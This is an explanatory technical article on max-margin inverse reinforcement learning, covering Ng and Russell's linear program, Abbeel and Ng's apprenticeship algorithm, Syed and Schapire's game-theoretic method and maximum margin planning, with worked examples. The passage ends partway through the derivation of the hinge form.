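# Max-margin inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward weights, regularising them, and how accurate they are

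## The problem: many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good under that reward. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Max-margin IRL is a family of methods that choose, from all the rewards that fit, one under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by as much as possible.

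Control theorists worked on a version of the problem long before machine learning researchers did. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace it to Kalman, who posed "inverse optimal control" in 1964 and solved it for single-input systems. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, raised the question for learning agents, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the mathematical form that most later work uses. They also found that many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, which is the difficulty that the rest of the field tries to address.

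### Rewards, policies and feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Its value is the expected total discounted reward from following it.

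Searching over all possible reward functions is hopeless in a large problem, so most methods assume a simple form. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state s by a list of known features φ(s), each a number between 0 and 1. In their driving example, one feature could record whether the car has just hit another car and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is then a weighted sum,

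R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

and the reward weights w are the only unknowns. This report-worthy simplification

 has a price. If the expert cares about something that no feature captures, no choice of weights is right. The expert's true weights are w* from here on, and an estimate of them is ŵ.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of a policy. Abbeel and Ng get there in three short steps:

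value of π = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The first step is the definition of value, the second substitutes the linear reward, and the third moves w outside the expectation, since w is the same at every step. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the vector of feature expectations, which gives the expected discounted total of each feature when an agent follows π. Two policies with the same μ have the same value for any weights, even if they behave differently at individual steps. An observer can estimate the expert's μ without knowing the reward, by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories.

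An IRL method is therefore given the MDP without its reward, the features and the demonstrations, and must return w. Recovering the reward is useful because copying the demonstrations can fail when conditions change. In Abbeel and Ng's example of highway driving, repeating an expert's trajectory fails because the traffic is different each time. Writing the reward by hand is also hard, since even competent drivers cannot specify how to weigh a safe following distance against a steady speed. Abbeel and Ng take the reward to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a slight change in the environment's noise can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and a planner can use it to compute a new policy. The best-known example they give is a helicopter that learned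 advanced manoeuvres from a reward over 24 features, which researchers had inferred from an expert pilot's flying.

Other users want the reward itself. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lists finding out what reward a natural system is optimising as an aim, alongside teaching skills. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a helpful robot that must serve a person's reward function without knowing it at the outset. Any reward that leads to the right behaviour is enough for copying a skill, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's own reward. But explaining an animal's choices, or acting on someone's behalf in a new situation, requires the correct weights.

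### Three routes

In a small example, a courier can walk from a depot to a customer by one of three routes, E, A or B, each six blocks long. Each block may be shaded, quiet or both, and these are the two features. Route E has 4 shaded blocks and 3 quiet ones, so its feature totals are (4, 3). Route A has totals (1, 4) and route B has (5, 1). Every walk ends after six blocks, so the totals don't need discounting and can be used as the feature expectations. The courier is the expert and takes E.

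Suppose the true weights are w* = (0.8, 0.6), so a shaded block is worth 0.8 to the courier and a quiet one 0.6. Route E then scores 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.0, while A scores 3.2 and B scores 4.6. An observer sees that the courier chose E and sees the feature totals, but not the weights.

The choice rules out any weights under which A or B would score higher than E. Subtracting the totals gives E − A = (3, −1) and E − B = (−1, 2), so the weights must satisfy

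3w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 and −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0.

In words, a quiet block is worth at least half as much as a shaded one and at most three times as much. The weights that pass both tests form the feasible set, which contains all reward weights that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. In the (w₁, w₂) plane, this set is a cone from the origin, bounded by the directions (2, 1) and (1, 3). The cone is 45 degrees wide, and w* lies inside it, about 10 degrees from the edge along (2, 1).

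| Weights (shade, quiet) | Score of E | Score of A | Score of B | Best route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 | E |
| (8, 6) | 50 | 32 | 46 | E |
| (1, 2) | 10 | 9 | 7 | E |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tie |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 5 | B |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 | A |

One walk has taught the observer a fair amount. A courier who cared only about shade would have taken B, and one who cared only about quiet would have taken A, so this one cares about both. Seven eighths of all directions are gone. (Policies that toss a coin between routes add nothing new: their feature expectations are averages of the three, and an average cannot score higher than the best of its parts.)

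What is left is still far from a single answer, for several separate reasons. The zero vector is in the feasible set, because a courier who values nothing is content with any route, E included. It fits every demonstration anyone could ever record, and it is useless. Scale is also free. Multiplying w* by ten multiplies every score by ten and leaves the order of the routes alone, so choices can reveal at most the ratio between weights. (A negative factor does matter, since it turns the order upside down.)

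Some differences in the weights also have no effect on how the available policies rank, so the expert's behaviour cannot reveal them. Suppose the observer adds a third feature, the number of blocks walked. It equals 6 on every route, so a weight c on it adds 6c to all three scores, and the courier would choose E whether they loved walking or hated it. If there were a fourth route of five blocks, c could affect the ranking, so whether a weight can be detected depends on the available alternatives. In general, if v·μ(π) is the same number for every policy π, then w and w + v rank all policies identically, and watching this expert in this environment cannot distinguish them, however long the observer watches. The same problem arises when features always move together. If the shaded blocks were exactly the quiet ones, only the sum of the weights on shade and quiet would affect the scores. Cao,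 Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

Even setting aside zero, scale and invisible directions, the three routes still leave the whole 45-degree cone, and weights inside it can rank the other routes differently. For example, (1, 2) also makes E the best route. If roadworks closed E, the courier would switch to B, which scores 4.6 under w*. A planner using (1, 2) would switch to A, which it scores at 9 against 7 for B, although A is worth only 3.2 to the courier. Both weight vectors explain the original walk perfectly, but (1, 2) leads to the worse choice once E is closed. This is a problem for the argument from transfer, because a reward carries over to new situations only to the extent that the estimate is in the right part of the feasible set.

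### Ng and Russell's condition and their program

In the example, the three routes gave two inequalities, but the number of deterministic policies in an MDP grows exponentially with the number of states. Ng and Russell found a way to describe the feasible set of a finite MDP without listing every policy. Their condition treats the reward as a vector r with one entry per state, so it needs no features. It assumes that the observer knows the expert's whole policy.

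Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes the expert's action in each state, and Pₐ the matrix when it takes some other action a. The vector v of state values under the expert's policy satisfies v = r + γPv: the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action leads to better states on average, that is, when Pv ≥ Pₐv in every state and for every other action. Putting in the expression for v gives the condition

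(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Everything to the left of r is known, so the feasible set is defined by a list of linear inequalities and, as with the three routes, is a cone with its tip at zero. Zero satisfies the condition, and so does any reward that is the same in every state. The abstract of the 2000 paper calls this degeneracy and describes it as a key issue in every case the paper treats.

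To pick one reward out of the cone, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own. The first is that the expert's action should beat the next-best action by a wide gap, summed over all states. The second is that the reward should be simple, and they measured simplicity by the L1 norm ‖r‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A penalty of this kind tends to leave most entries at exactly zero. The resulting problem is:

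maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r]ₛ − λ‖r‖₁

subject to the optimality condition above and to |r(s)| ≤ r_max in every state.

The minimum runs over the actions that the expert did not take in state s, so each term is the margin by which the expert's action beats the best alternative. The number λ sets how heavily this objective penalises complicated rewards; other methods use the same letter for different penalties. Without the cap r_max, if any feasible reward scored above zero, doubling it would double the score, so there would be no maximum. The minimum and the absolute values can both be rewritten in standard linear form, which makes the problem a linear program that ordinary software can solve reliably. This was the first use in IRL of the approach that max-margin methods share, which is to maximise a gap while using a penalty to constrain the reward.

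A two-state example can be solved by hand. A cat can be on the floor or on the windowsill, and at each step it can stay or move. It always goes to the sill and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the value of the sill is 10 times its reward, and the value of the floor is the floor's reward plus 9 times the sill's. The condition then reduces to r(sill) ≥ r(floor), which leaves half of all possible rewards. In both states, the value of the next state is r(sill) − r(floor) higher under the cat's action than under the other, so with r_max = 1 the program maximises 2[r(sill) − r(floor)] − λ(|r(sill)| + |r(floor)|). The solution is +1 for the sill and −1 for the floor when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2.

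Both parts of that result also hold in larger problems. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a critical value of λ at and above which the zero reward is optimal, so too strong a penalty brings back the solution the program was meant to avoid. They suggest searching for a λ just below that value to get the simplest non-trivial reward. In the cat example, the program assigns 1 to the sill and −1 to the floor, as if the cat disliked the floor as much as it liked the sill. A cat that was indifferent to the floor, with rewards of 1 and 0, would have behaved the same way. The −1 comes from the program's objective, which favours a wide gap, and nothing in the cat's behaviour supports it over 0.

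In a larger test, Zhu and colleagues gave the program the complete optimal policy for a 16 by 16 grid in which each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and a random reward would score around 0. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy in 94% of the cells. This was one grid with one reward and a flawless expert, which is about as favourable a case as there is, and a cosine of 0.85 still puts the two reward vectors about 32 degrees apart. The agreement in behaviour looks closer than the agreement in reward, as expected, because the program's constraints enforce matching behaviour but its preferences don't guarantee that it recovers the true reward.

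Observers more often have a handful of recorded trajectories than an expert's complete policy. For this case, Ng and Russell returned to a reward made of weighted features. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, their procedure chooses weights that make the differences between the expert's estimated value and the values of a set of candidate policies large. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats. The procedure compares whole policies, as the earlier example compared whole routes. Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on the same loop.

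### Margin, norm and point estimate

Under weights w, the expert's margin over an alternative policy π is w·(μ_E − μ(π)), where μ_E is the expert's feature expectations. Under w* the courier's route has a margin of 1.8 over A and 0.4 over B. The smaller margin matters more because it measures how clearly the expert's choice beats its closest rival. A weight vector belongs to the feasible set when its smallest margin is zero or more. The smallest margin is exactly zero on the two edges of the cone, where route E ties with B at (2, 1) and with A at (1, 3).

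The size of a margin is meaningful only once the scale of the weights is fixed. The weights (8, 6) describe a courier with the same tastes as w*, but they make the margins ten times larger, at 18 and 4. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models, notes that a required margin of 1 is arbitrary because it rescales with the weights. To fix the scale, we can measure the length of the weight vector with a norm and compare only vectors of equal length. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(w₁² + w₂²), which is 1 for w* and 10 for (8, 6). The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for w*. The choice of norm affects which weights are selected. Abbeel and Ng cap the L2 norm at 1, whereas Ng and Russell had capped each entry and penalised the L1 norm.

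A method that returns a single vector from the feasible set gives a point estimate, and it needs a rule for choosing that vector. Taking the one with the widest margin is one possible rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which learns from several imperfect demonstrators, first adds constraints to narrow the feasible set, then takes a reward that maximises the demonstrators' lead over a baseline. More than one reward may still achieve that maximum.

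The three routes give reason to doubt that choosing the widest margin is a good way to find the expert's own weights. Equal weights, scaled to length 1, are about (0.71, 0.71). Under them, E's reward exceeds A's by 1.41 and B's by 0.71, so the smallest margin is 0.71, compared with 0.4 under the true weights, w*. A method that looks for the widest margin among weights of length 1 will therefore not choose w*, even though the courier made no mistake and the observer knows every route exactly.

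## Finding weights that separate the expert from other policies

Abbeel and Ng built on Ng and Russell's loop, which keeps a set of rival policies and adds a new one each time the weights change. They proved that, with a suitable stopping rule, the loop ends with a policy about as good as the expert's.

### The loop

Write μ⁽ʲ⁾ for the feature expectations of the j-th policy in the set. A run goes like this:

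1. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the largest t, and the weights w that achieve it, such that w·μ_E ≥ w·μ⁽ʲ⁾ + t for every policy in the set and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the set and go back to step 2.

The number t is the expert's smallest margin over the policies found so far. The constraints in step 2 are linear except for the cap on the length of w. That cap makes the step a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell could use a linear program.

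Step 2 can also be solved as a support vector machine (SVM) problem. An SVM is a classifier that separates two groups of labelled points with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. If we label μ_E as +1 and every μ⁽ʲ⁾ as −1, the w of step 2 is the unit vector perpendicular to the SVM's boundary. Any SVM solver can therefore find w, even though one of the groups has only one member.

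Each policy in the set can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations. The convex hull of these points, the shape formed by filling in everything between them, contains the feature expectations of every mixture of the policies. If μ_E lies outside the hull, the largest possible t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest point of the hull, and w points from that point towards μ_E.

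In the courier example, suppose the starting policy is route A. The only constraint involves E − A = (3, −1), so w points in the direction of (3, −1) and t is the length of that vector, √10 ≈ 3.16.

| Round | Routes in the set | w | t | Best route under w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | (0.95, −0.32) | 3.16 | B |
| 2 | A, B | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | E |
| 3 | A, B, E | any feasible vector | 0 | (stop) |

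The first guess is poor, giving quiet a negative weight only because A is quieter than E. With these weights, B scores 4.43 and E only 2.85, so planning returns B. With both A and B in the set, the nearest point of the hull to E is (3.4, 2.2), on the line between them. This gives w = (0.6, 0.8), under which E scores 4.8 and both rivals score 3.8. Planning now returns E, and adding it to the set reduces t to zero because E's margin over itself is zero.

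In round 3, the expert's margin over its own route is zero whatever the weights are, so every vector in the feasible set with length at most 1, including the zero vector, achieves t = 0. An observer who wants weights has to use the ones from round 2, (0.6, 0.8).

That vector is 16 degrees from the true w* = (0.8, 0.6). The estimation error, the length of ŵ − w* divided by the length of w*, is 0.28, and the estimate puts the larger weight on the feature the courier cares about less. It also gives A and B equal scores, because the rivals that limit the smallest margin always score the same. So if roadworks close E, a planner using (0.6, 0.8) has no basis for choosing B, the courier's second choice, over A.

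### From a list of policies to one policy

The algorithm returns the list of policies but no weights. For any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list scores within ε of the expert, but which one depends on w*. Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways to choose. A designer can inspect the policies and keep one that behaves acceptably, or a second quadratic program can find the point of the hull nearest to μ_E and the proportions λ of each policy that produce it. With the second method, the agent draws one policy at the start of each run, with probabilities λ, and follows it to the end.

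If the courier's observer had set ε = 1, the loop would have stopped in round 2 with a mixture of 40% A and 60% B. Its feature totals are (3.4, 2.2) and it is worth 4.04 under w*, against 5.0 for E, a shortfall of 0.96 that is just within the tolerance. With k features, a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies. The agent can also follow a single randomised policy instead of choosing at random between whole policies. According to *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), this policy has the same feature expectations as the mixture if it takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does.

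### The projection variant

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program inside the loop. It replaces the whole hull with a single running point μ̄, which starts at μ⁽⁰⁾. In each round the weights are simply

w = μ_E − μ̄,

and planning with those weights returns a policy with feature expectations μ. The running point then moves to the place on the line from μ̄ to μ that is closest to μ_E:

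μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄), where α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖².

For the courier, μ̄ starts at A = (1, 4), so w = (3, −1) and planning returns B as before. The step size is α = 15/25 = 0.6, which moves μ̄ to (3.4, 2.2) and gives w = (0.6, 0.8), the same vector as the quadratic program. In the next round, planning returns E, μ̄ moves to E, and w becomes (0, 0). The two variants can differ when the set holds more policies, because the projection step searches only one line instead of the whole hull.

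Zahavy and colleagues recognised this procedure as an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956 and minimises a convex function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, and the set contains the feature expectations of all mixtures of policies. Projecting onto this set directly is impractical because it can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, but solving a linear problem over it is ordinary planning with a known reward. The connection also led to a faster algorithm, which adds "away steps" that cut the share of early policies that no longer help. With these steps, the error shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds.

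Planning takes most of the computation in either variant, because every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) argue in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that this rules out large, high-dimensional environments, and that results can degrade badly when the planner does not reach the optimum.

### Two theorems

The performance guarantee rests on one line of algebra. If the feature expectations of a policy π̃ are within ε of the expert's, then

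|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

for any true weights of length at most 1. (The theorems assume ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1, which implies this.) The inequality holds for all such weights at once, so nobody has to know w* to use it.

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem bounds the number of rounds. Both variants reach t ≤ ε after at most a constant times

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

rounds. To see why, take the current nearest point μ̄, at distance t from μ_E. Planning finds the policy with the highest w·μ, and the expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the new point lies at least as far along w as μ_E does. The line from μ̄ to the new point therefore passes closer to μ_E than μ̄ is. How much closer depends on how far to the side the new point can be. Every feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two points are more than √k/(1 − γ) apart, and some trigonometry gives

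new distance / old distance ≤ √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²t²).

The bound comes from multiplying these factors until the distance falls below ε. The factor approaches 1 as t shrinks, so in the worst case progress is slowest near the end.

The second theorem deals with the fact that an observer has only an estimate μ̂_E, averaged over m recorded trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is worth at most ε less than the expert's, provided that

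m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded numbers is far from its expected value. Applying it to each feature and adding up the chances of failure shows that, with this many trajectories, every component of μ̂_E is probably within ε/(2√k) of its true value. The whole vector is then within ε/2 of the truth, and the algorithm matches μ̂_E to within ε/2, so the total error is at most ε. If the features can't fully express the true reward, the performance guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest resulting error in any state.

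With k = 64 features, a discount of 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second bound is about 10 million trajectories. This ε is strict but not absurd, since it is 1% of the highest possible value, 100. For the same ε, the bound in the proof of the first theorem is about 8.6 million rounds of planning.

### What happened in the gridworld

Those values of k and γ come from Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, which has 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region. Each move has a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction. About one region in ten carries a positive reward, drawn at random. With μ_E known exactly, Abbeel and Ng plotted only 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. The two variants converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead. With sampled demonstrations, the algorithm needed only a few trajectories to perform close to the expert's level. Copying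 the expert's recorded actions and acting at random elsewhere required far more trajectories. When the algorithm was given the locations of the rewarded regions in advance, it needed even fewer.

The gap between a few trajectories and 10 million has several causes. The bound has to hold for any features and any weights, and it requires each of the 64 totals, which could be as large as 100, to be right to within 1/16. In the gridworld exactly one feature is active at each step, so the totals can't all be large together, and an error in the total for an unrewarded region doesn't change the total reward. The measure of success was also generous, because the reported result was for the best policy on the returned list, judged by the true reward, which a real observer doesn't have. The experiment supports the claim that the expert's performance can be matched with few trajectories in practice,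 but it did not measure how close the recovered weights were to the true ones.

### Five driving styles

The second experiment does print weights. One of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a highway where the car always moved faster than the traffic. The reward had 15 features: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the closest car in its lane, with a distance of zero meaning a collision. After 30 rounds for each style, the authors chose a policy by inspection. In every case it reproduced the style, at least to the eye. These are the weights behind the chosen policies, for the six features that Abbeel and Ng report:

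| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
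| Right lane nasty: off-road right, return to hit cars | 0.108 | −0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng say that the values "generally make intuitive sense", but note that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The values in the collision column do make sense, since they have the right sign for all four drivers who cared about other cars and are close to zero for the one who didn't.

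The finer detail is less convincing. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but before rounding the two weights are 0.0078 and 0.0077. The middle-lane driver's right lane comes out almost twice as bad as the left, which nothing in the description of the style explains. The right-lane-nasty driver spent 71% of the time off the road, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the verge. (The nine distance weights that the authors left out could account for that.)

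The signs of the lane weights mean less than they seem to. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so adding the same number to all five position weights doesn't affect behaviour, just as the weight on blocks walked doesn't in the courier example. The five position weights in every row add up to zero, apart from rounding, because w is proportional to the difference between two vectors of feature expectations, and the five positions have the same total in both.

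### Why the guarantee stops at performance

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that the guarantee covers the policy's performance and not the reward. The process that improves the policy also makes the reward weights less reliable.

The weight vector w is the difference between μ̂_E and μ̄, and the algorithm is designed to make those two vectors equal. As they get closer, the difference shrinks, but the sampling error in μ̂_E stays the same size. Once the error is as long as the true difference, w can point in almost any direction.

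In the courier example, suppose the observer's records are slightly off, so that route E appears to average 4.1 shaded blocks and 2.9 quiet ones. In round 2, the error changes the true difference of (0.6, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.7), a turn of 8 degrees. Now suppose a run has reached a mixture that uses E 90% of the time and the earlier mix of A and B for the rest. Its totals are (3.94, 2.92), so the true difference is (0.06, 0.08), still in the same direction. The observer instead calculates (0.16, −0.02), a turn of 60 degrees, which implies that the courier dislikes quiet and should have taken B. These weights are outside the feasible set, even though the mixture is worth 4.90 out of a possible 5.0.

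Running the loop for longer doesn't help. Zahavy and colleagues note that an estimated μ̂_E may lie outside the set that policies can reach, and that α must then stay between 0 and 1. The running point then settles at the reachable point closest to the estimate, and w settles at the remaining gap. With the estimate (4.1, 2.9), the gap is (0.04, 0.02), which lies on the edge of the feasible cone where E ties with B. If the records had been off by the same amount in the opposite direction, the gap would have been (0.02, 0.06), on the other edge, where E ties with A. Both vectors are feasible, and which one the loop returns depends only on the recording errors.

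Stopping early avoids this problem but makes the result depend on an arbitrary starting policy, which is how quiet got its negative weight in round 1. The first w also depends on the units of the features. If the observer had counted shade in half-blocks, the first estimate's weights per block of shade and quiet would have been in the ratio 12 to −1 instead of 3 to −1. Neu and Szepesvári (2008) warn in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the projection method can produce "wildly differing reward functions" when the scaling changes. They needed a single weight vector to train software that analyses sentences, so they dropped the mixing step and kept the vector that did best on held-out data. That is a sensible way to choose weights for a task, but it again selects them by the behaviour they produce.

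Maximum margin planning, a later method that adds margin losses and slack, can have the same sensitivity. In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, Boularias and Chaib-Draa analysed how errors in estimated feature totals affect its weights and found that, without regularisation, a small change in the estimate can make the weights change abruptly.

### Using known signs to beat the expert

Matching feature expectations has a drawback even for someone who cares only about performance, because if the expert is bad, the apprentice will be equally bad. Syed and Schapire addressed this problem in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). Their method uses the fact, which Abbeel and Ng leave out, that people often know whether a feature is good or bad even if they can't say how much it matters. If every feature is written so that more of it is better, then no true weight is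 negative, and the weights can be scaled to add up to 1.

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The apprentice picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent picks the weights, within those limits, that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert. When v* is positive, the apprentice beats the expert by at least v* under any permitted weights.

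Suppose a careless courier takes a fourth route, D, with 3 shaded blocks and 2 quiet ones. The projection method would reproduce those totals, which are worth 3.6 under w*. Route E has one more block of each kind, so if shade and quiet are both known to be good, E is better whatever their exact weights. The game selects E, which is worth 5.0 under w*.

To solve the game, the algorithm starts with equal weights and plans a policy for them. It then multiplies each weight by a factor, which is smaller the more the apprentice's total for that feature exceeds the expert's, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This gives more weight to features on which the apprentice lags. The algorithm then plans again with the new weights. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. For a given accuracy, the number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and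 Ng's bound.

Syed and Schapire compared the projection method with the game-based method in a driving simulator with features for speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. An expert who drove fast and ignored other cars had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method matched that rate, while the game-based apprentice drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and often left the road, and the projection method copied all of this behaviour. The game-based apprentice drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It behaved exactly the same way in a separate run with no expert, so its behaviour came from the known signs of the reward weights, and the bad expert's demonstration had no visible effect.

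The advantage depends on getting the signs of the weights right. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when its sign is uncertain. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the method goes back to imitating the expert. The game also doesn't give a better estimate of the weights, because an opponent chooses them to make the apprentice do as badly as possible relative to the expert. In the careless courier example, every non-negative weight vector that makes E the best route is equally good for the opponent, so solving the game does not narrow down what the courier wants.

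## Making worse plans lose by more: maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng's loop and Syed and Schapire's game both learn from an expert in one environment and return a policy, or a mixture of policies, for that same environment. But an outdoor robot has to cross ground that no expert has driven. It usually has a planner, a program that finds the lowest-cost path across a map once every cell has a cost, and engineers hand-write the rule that turns sensor readings into costs. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) showed how to learn that rule from example paths. A cost is a negative reward, so the method, maximum margin planning (MMP), also learns reward weights.

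### One set of weights for many maps

Ratliff and colleagues treated the task as structured prediction, in which a program predicts a whole object with interdependent parts, such as a sentence's grammatical structure or, here, a path. A program that predicts each step separately can get most steps right and still never reach the goal.

Each training example consists of a map, features for every state and action on it, a start, a goal and the teacher's path. The maps can all be different, and they share only the weights w. Because the weights apply to features rather than places, a planner can use them on a new map.

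Extra maps can also shrink the feasible set. Suppose that in a second neighbourhood the observer sees the courier choose a route with 4 shaded blocks and 2 quiet ones over a route with 3 of each. Shade must then be worth at least as much as quiet, which narrows the cone of feasible weights from 45 degrees to 18. The shortest weight vector that gives the courier's choices a margin of at least 1 on both maps is (3, 2). It is 3 degrees from the direction of w*, whereas the estimate from the first map alone was 16 degrees away. The second neighbourhood helps only because it offers a trade-off that the first did not.

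### The quadratic program

MMP requires a larger margin over worse rivals, whereas Abbeel and Ng's loop uses the same margin for all of them. A margin loss ℓ measures how badly each rival departs from the demonstration. For path planning, Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the states that a path visits and the teacher's path doesn't. They got somewhat better results from a smoothed version that penalises nearby paths less. Other losses work too if they are never negative and are sums of terms for individual states and actions.

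For n maps, the program is:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢ ζᵢ^q

subject to w·μᵢ(expert) + ζᵢ ≥ max over π of [w·μᵢ(π) + ℓᵢ(π)] for every map i.

Here μᵢ(π) is the vector of feature expectations of policy π on map i. The constraint requires the expert to score higher than every policy by at least that policy's loss. The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which the expert falls short of this margin, and C sets how heavily slack is penalised. (The paper writes C as γ, which usually denotes the discount factor.) The numbers βᵢ can correct for paths of different lengths, and q is 1 if the penalty applies to the slack or 2 if it applies to the slack squared.

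The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, explains that without this term, any lead, however tiny, could satisfy the constraints if the weights were large enough. In the courier example, if the required margins over A and B are both 1 and there is no slack, the program gives (0.6, 0.8), the same vector as round 2 of Abbeel and Ng's loop. The vectors match because finding the shortest weights with a margin of 1 is, apart from scale, the same problem as finding the widest margin among weights of length 1.

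The maximum in the constraint covers every policy, and a map has far too many to list. But ℓ is a sum over states and actions, so the maximum is simply the best achievable value in an MDP whose reward is w·φ(s,a) + ℓ(s,a), where φ(s,a) lists the features of taking action a in state s. Linear programming gives another way to write that value. For each map, we can add a vector v with one entry per state and replace the constraint with two sets of linear inequalities:

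w·μ(expert) + ζ ≥ Σₛ p₀(s) v(s)

v(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + ℓ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Here p₀ is the distribution over starting states, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and γ is again the discount factor. The second line relaxes the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the largest achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Any v that satisfies the relaxed form is at least as large as the optimal value in every state, so if the expert's score plus slack is at least the starting value under such a v, it is also at least the best loss-augmented score of any policy.

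The number of inequalities now grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and training examples, but it is still large. A map of 100 by 100 cells with eight possible moves per cell needs about 80,000 inequalities and 10,000 extra variables, and each further map adds as many again.

### The hinge form

At the minimum, each slack is exactly as large as it needs to be, because extra slack costs money and buys nothing. It is also never negative, since the expert's own policy is one of the candidates in the maximum and has a loss of zero. We can therefore substitute the shortfall for ζᵢ and drop the constraints. Dividing by C and writing λ for 1/C gives the hinge form:

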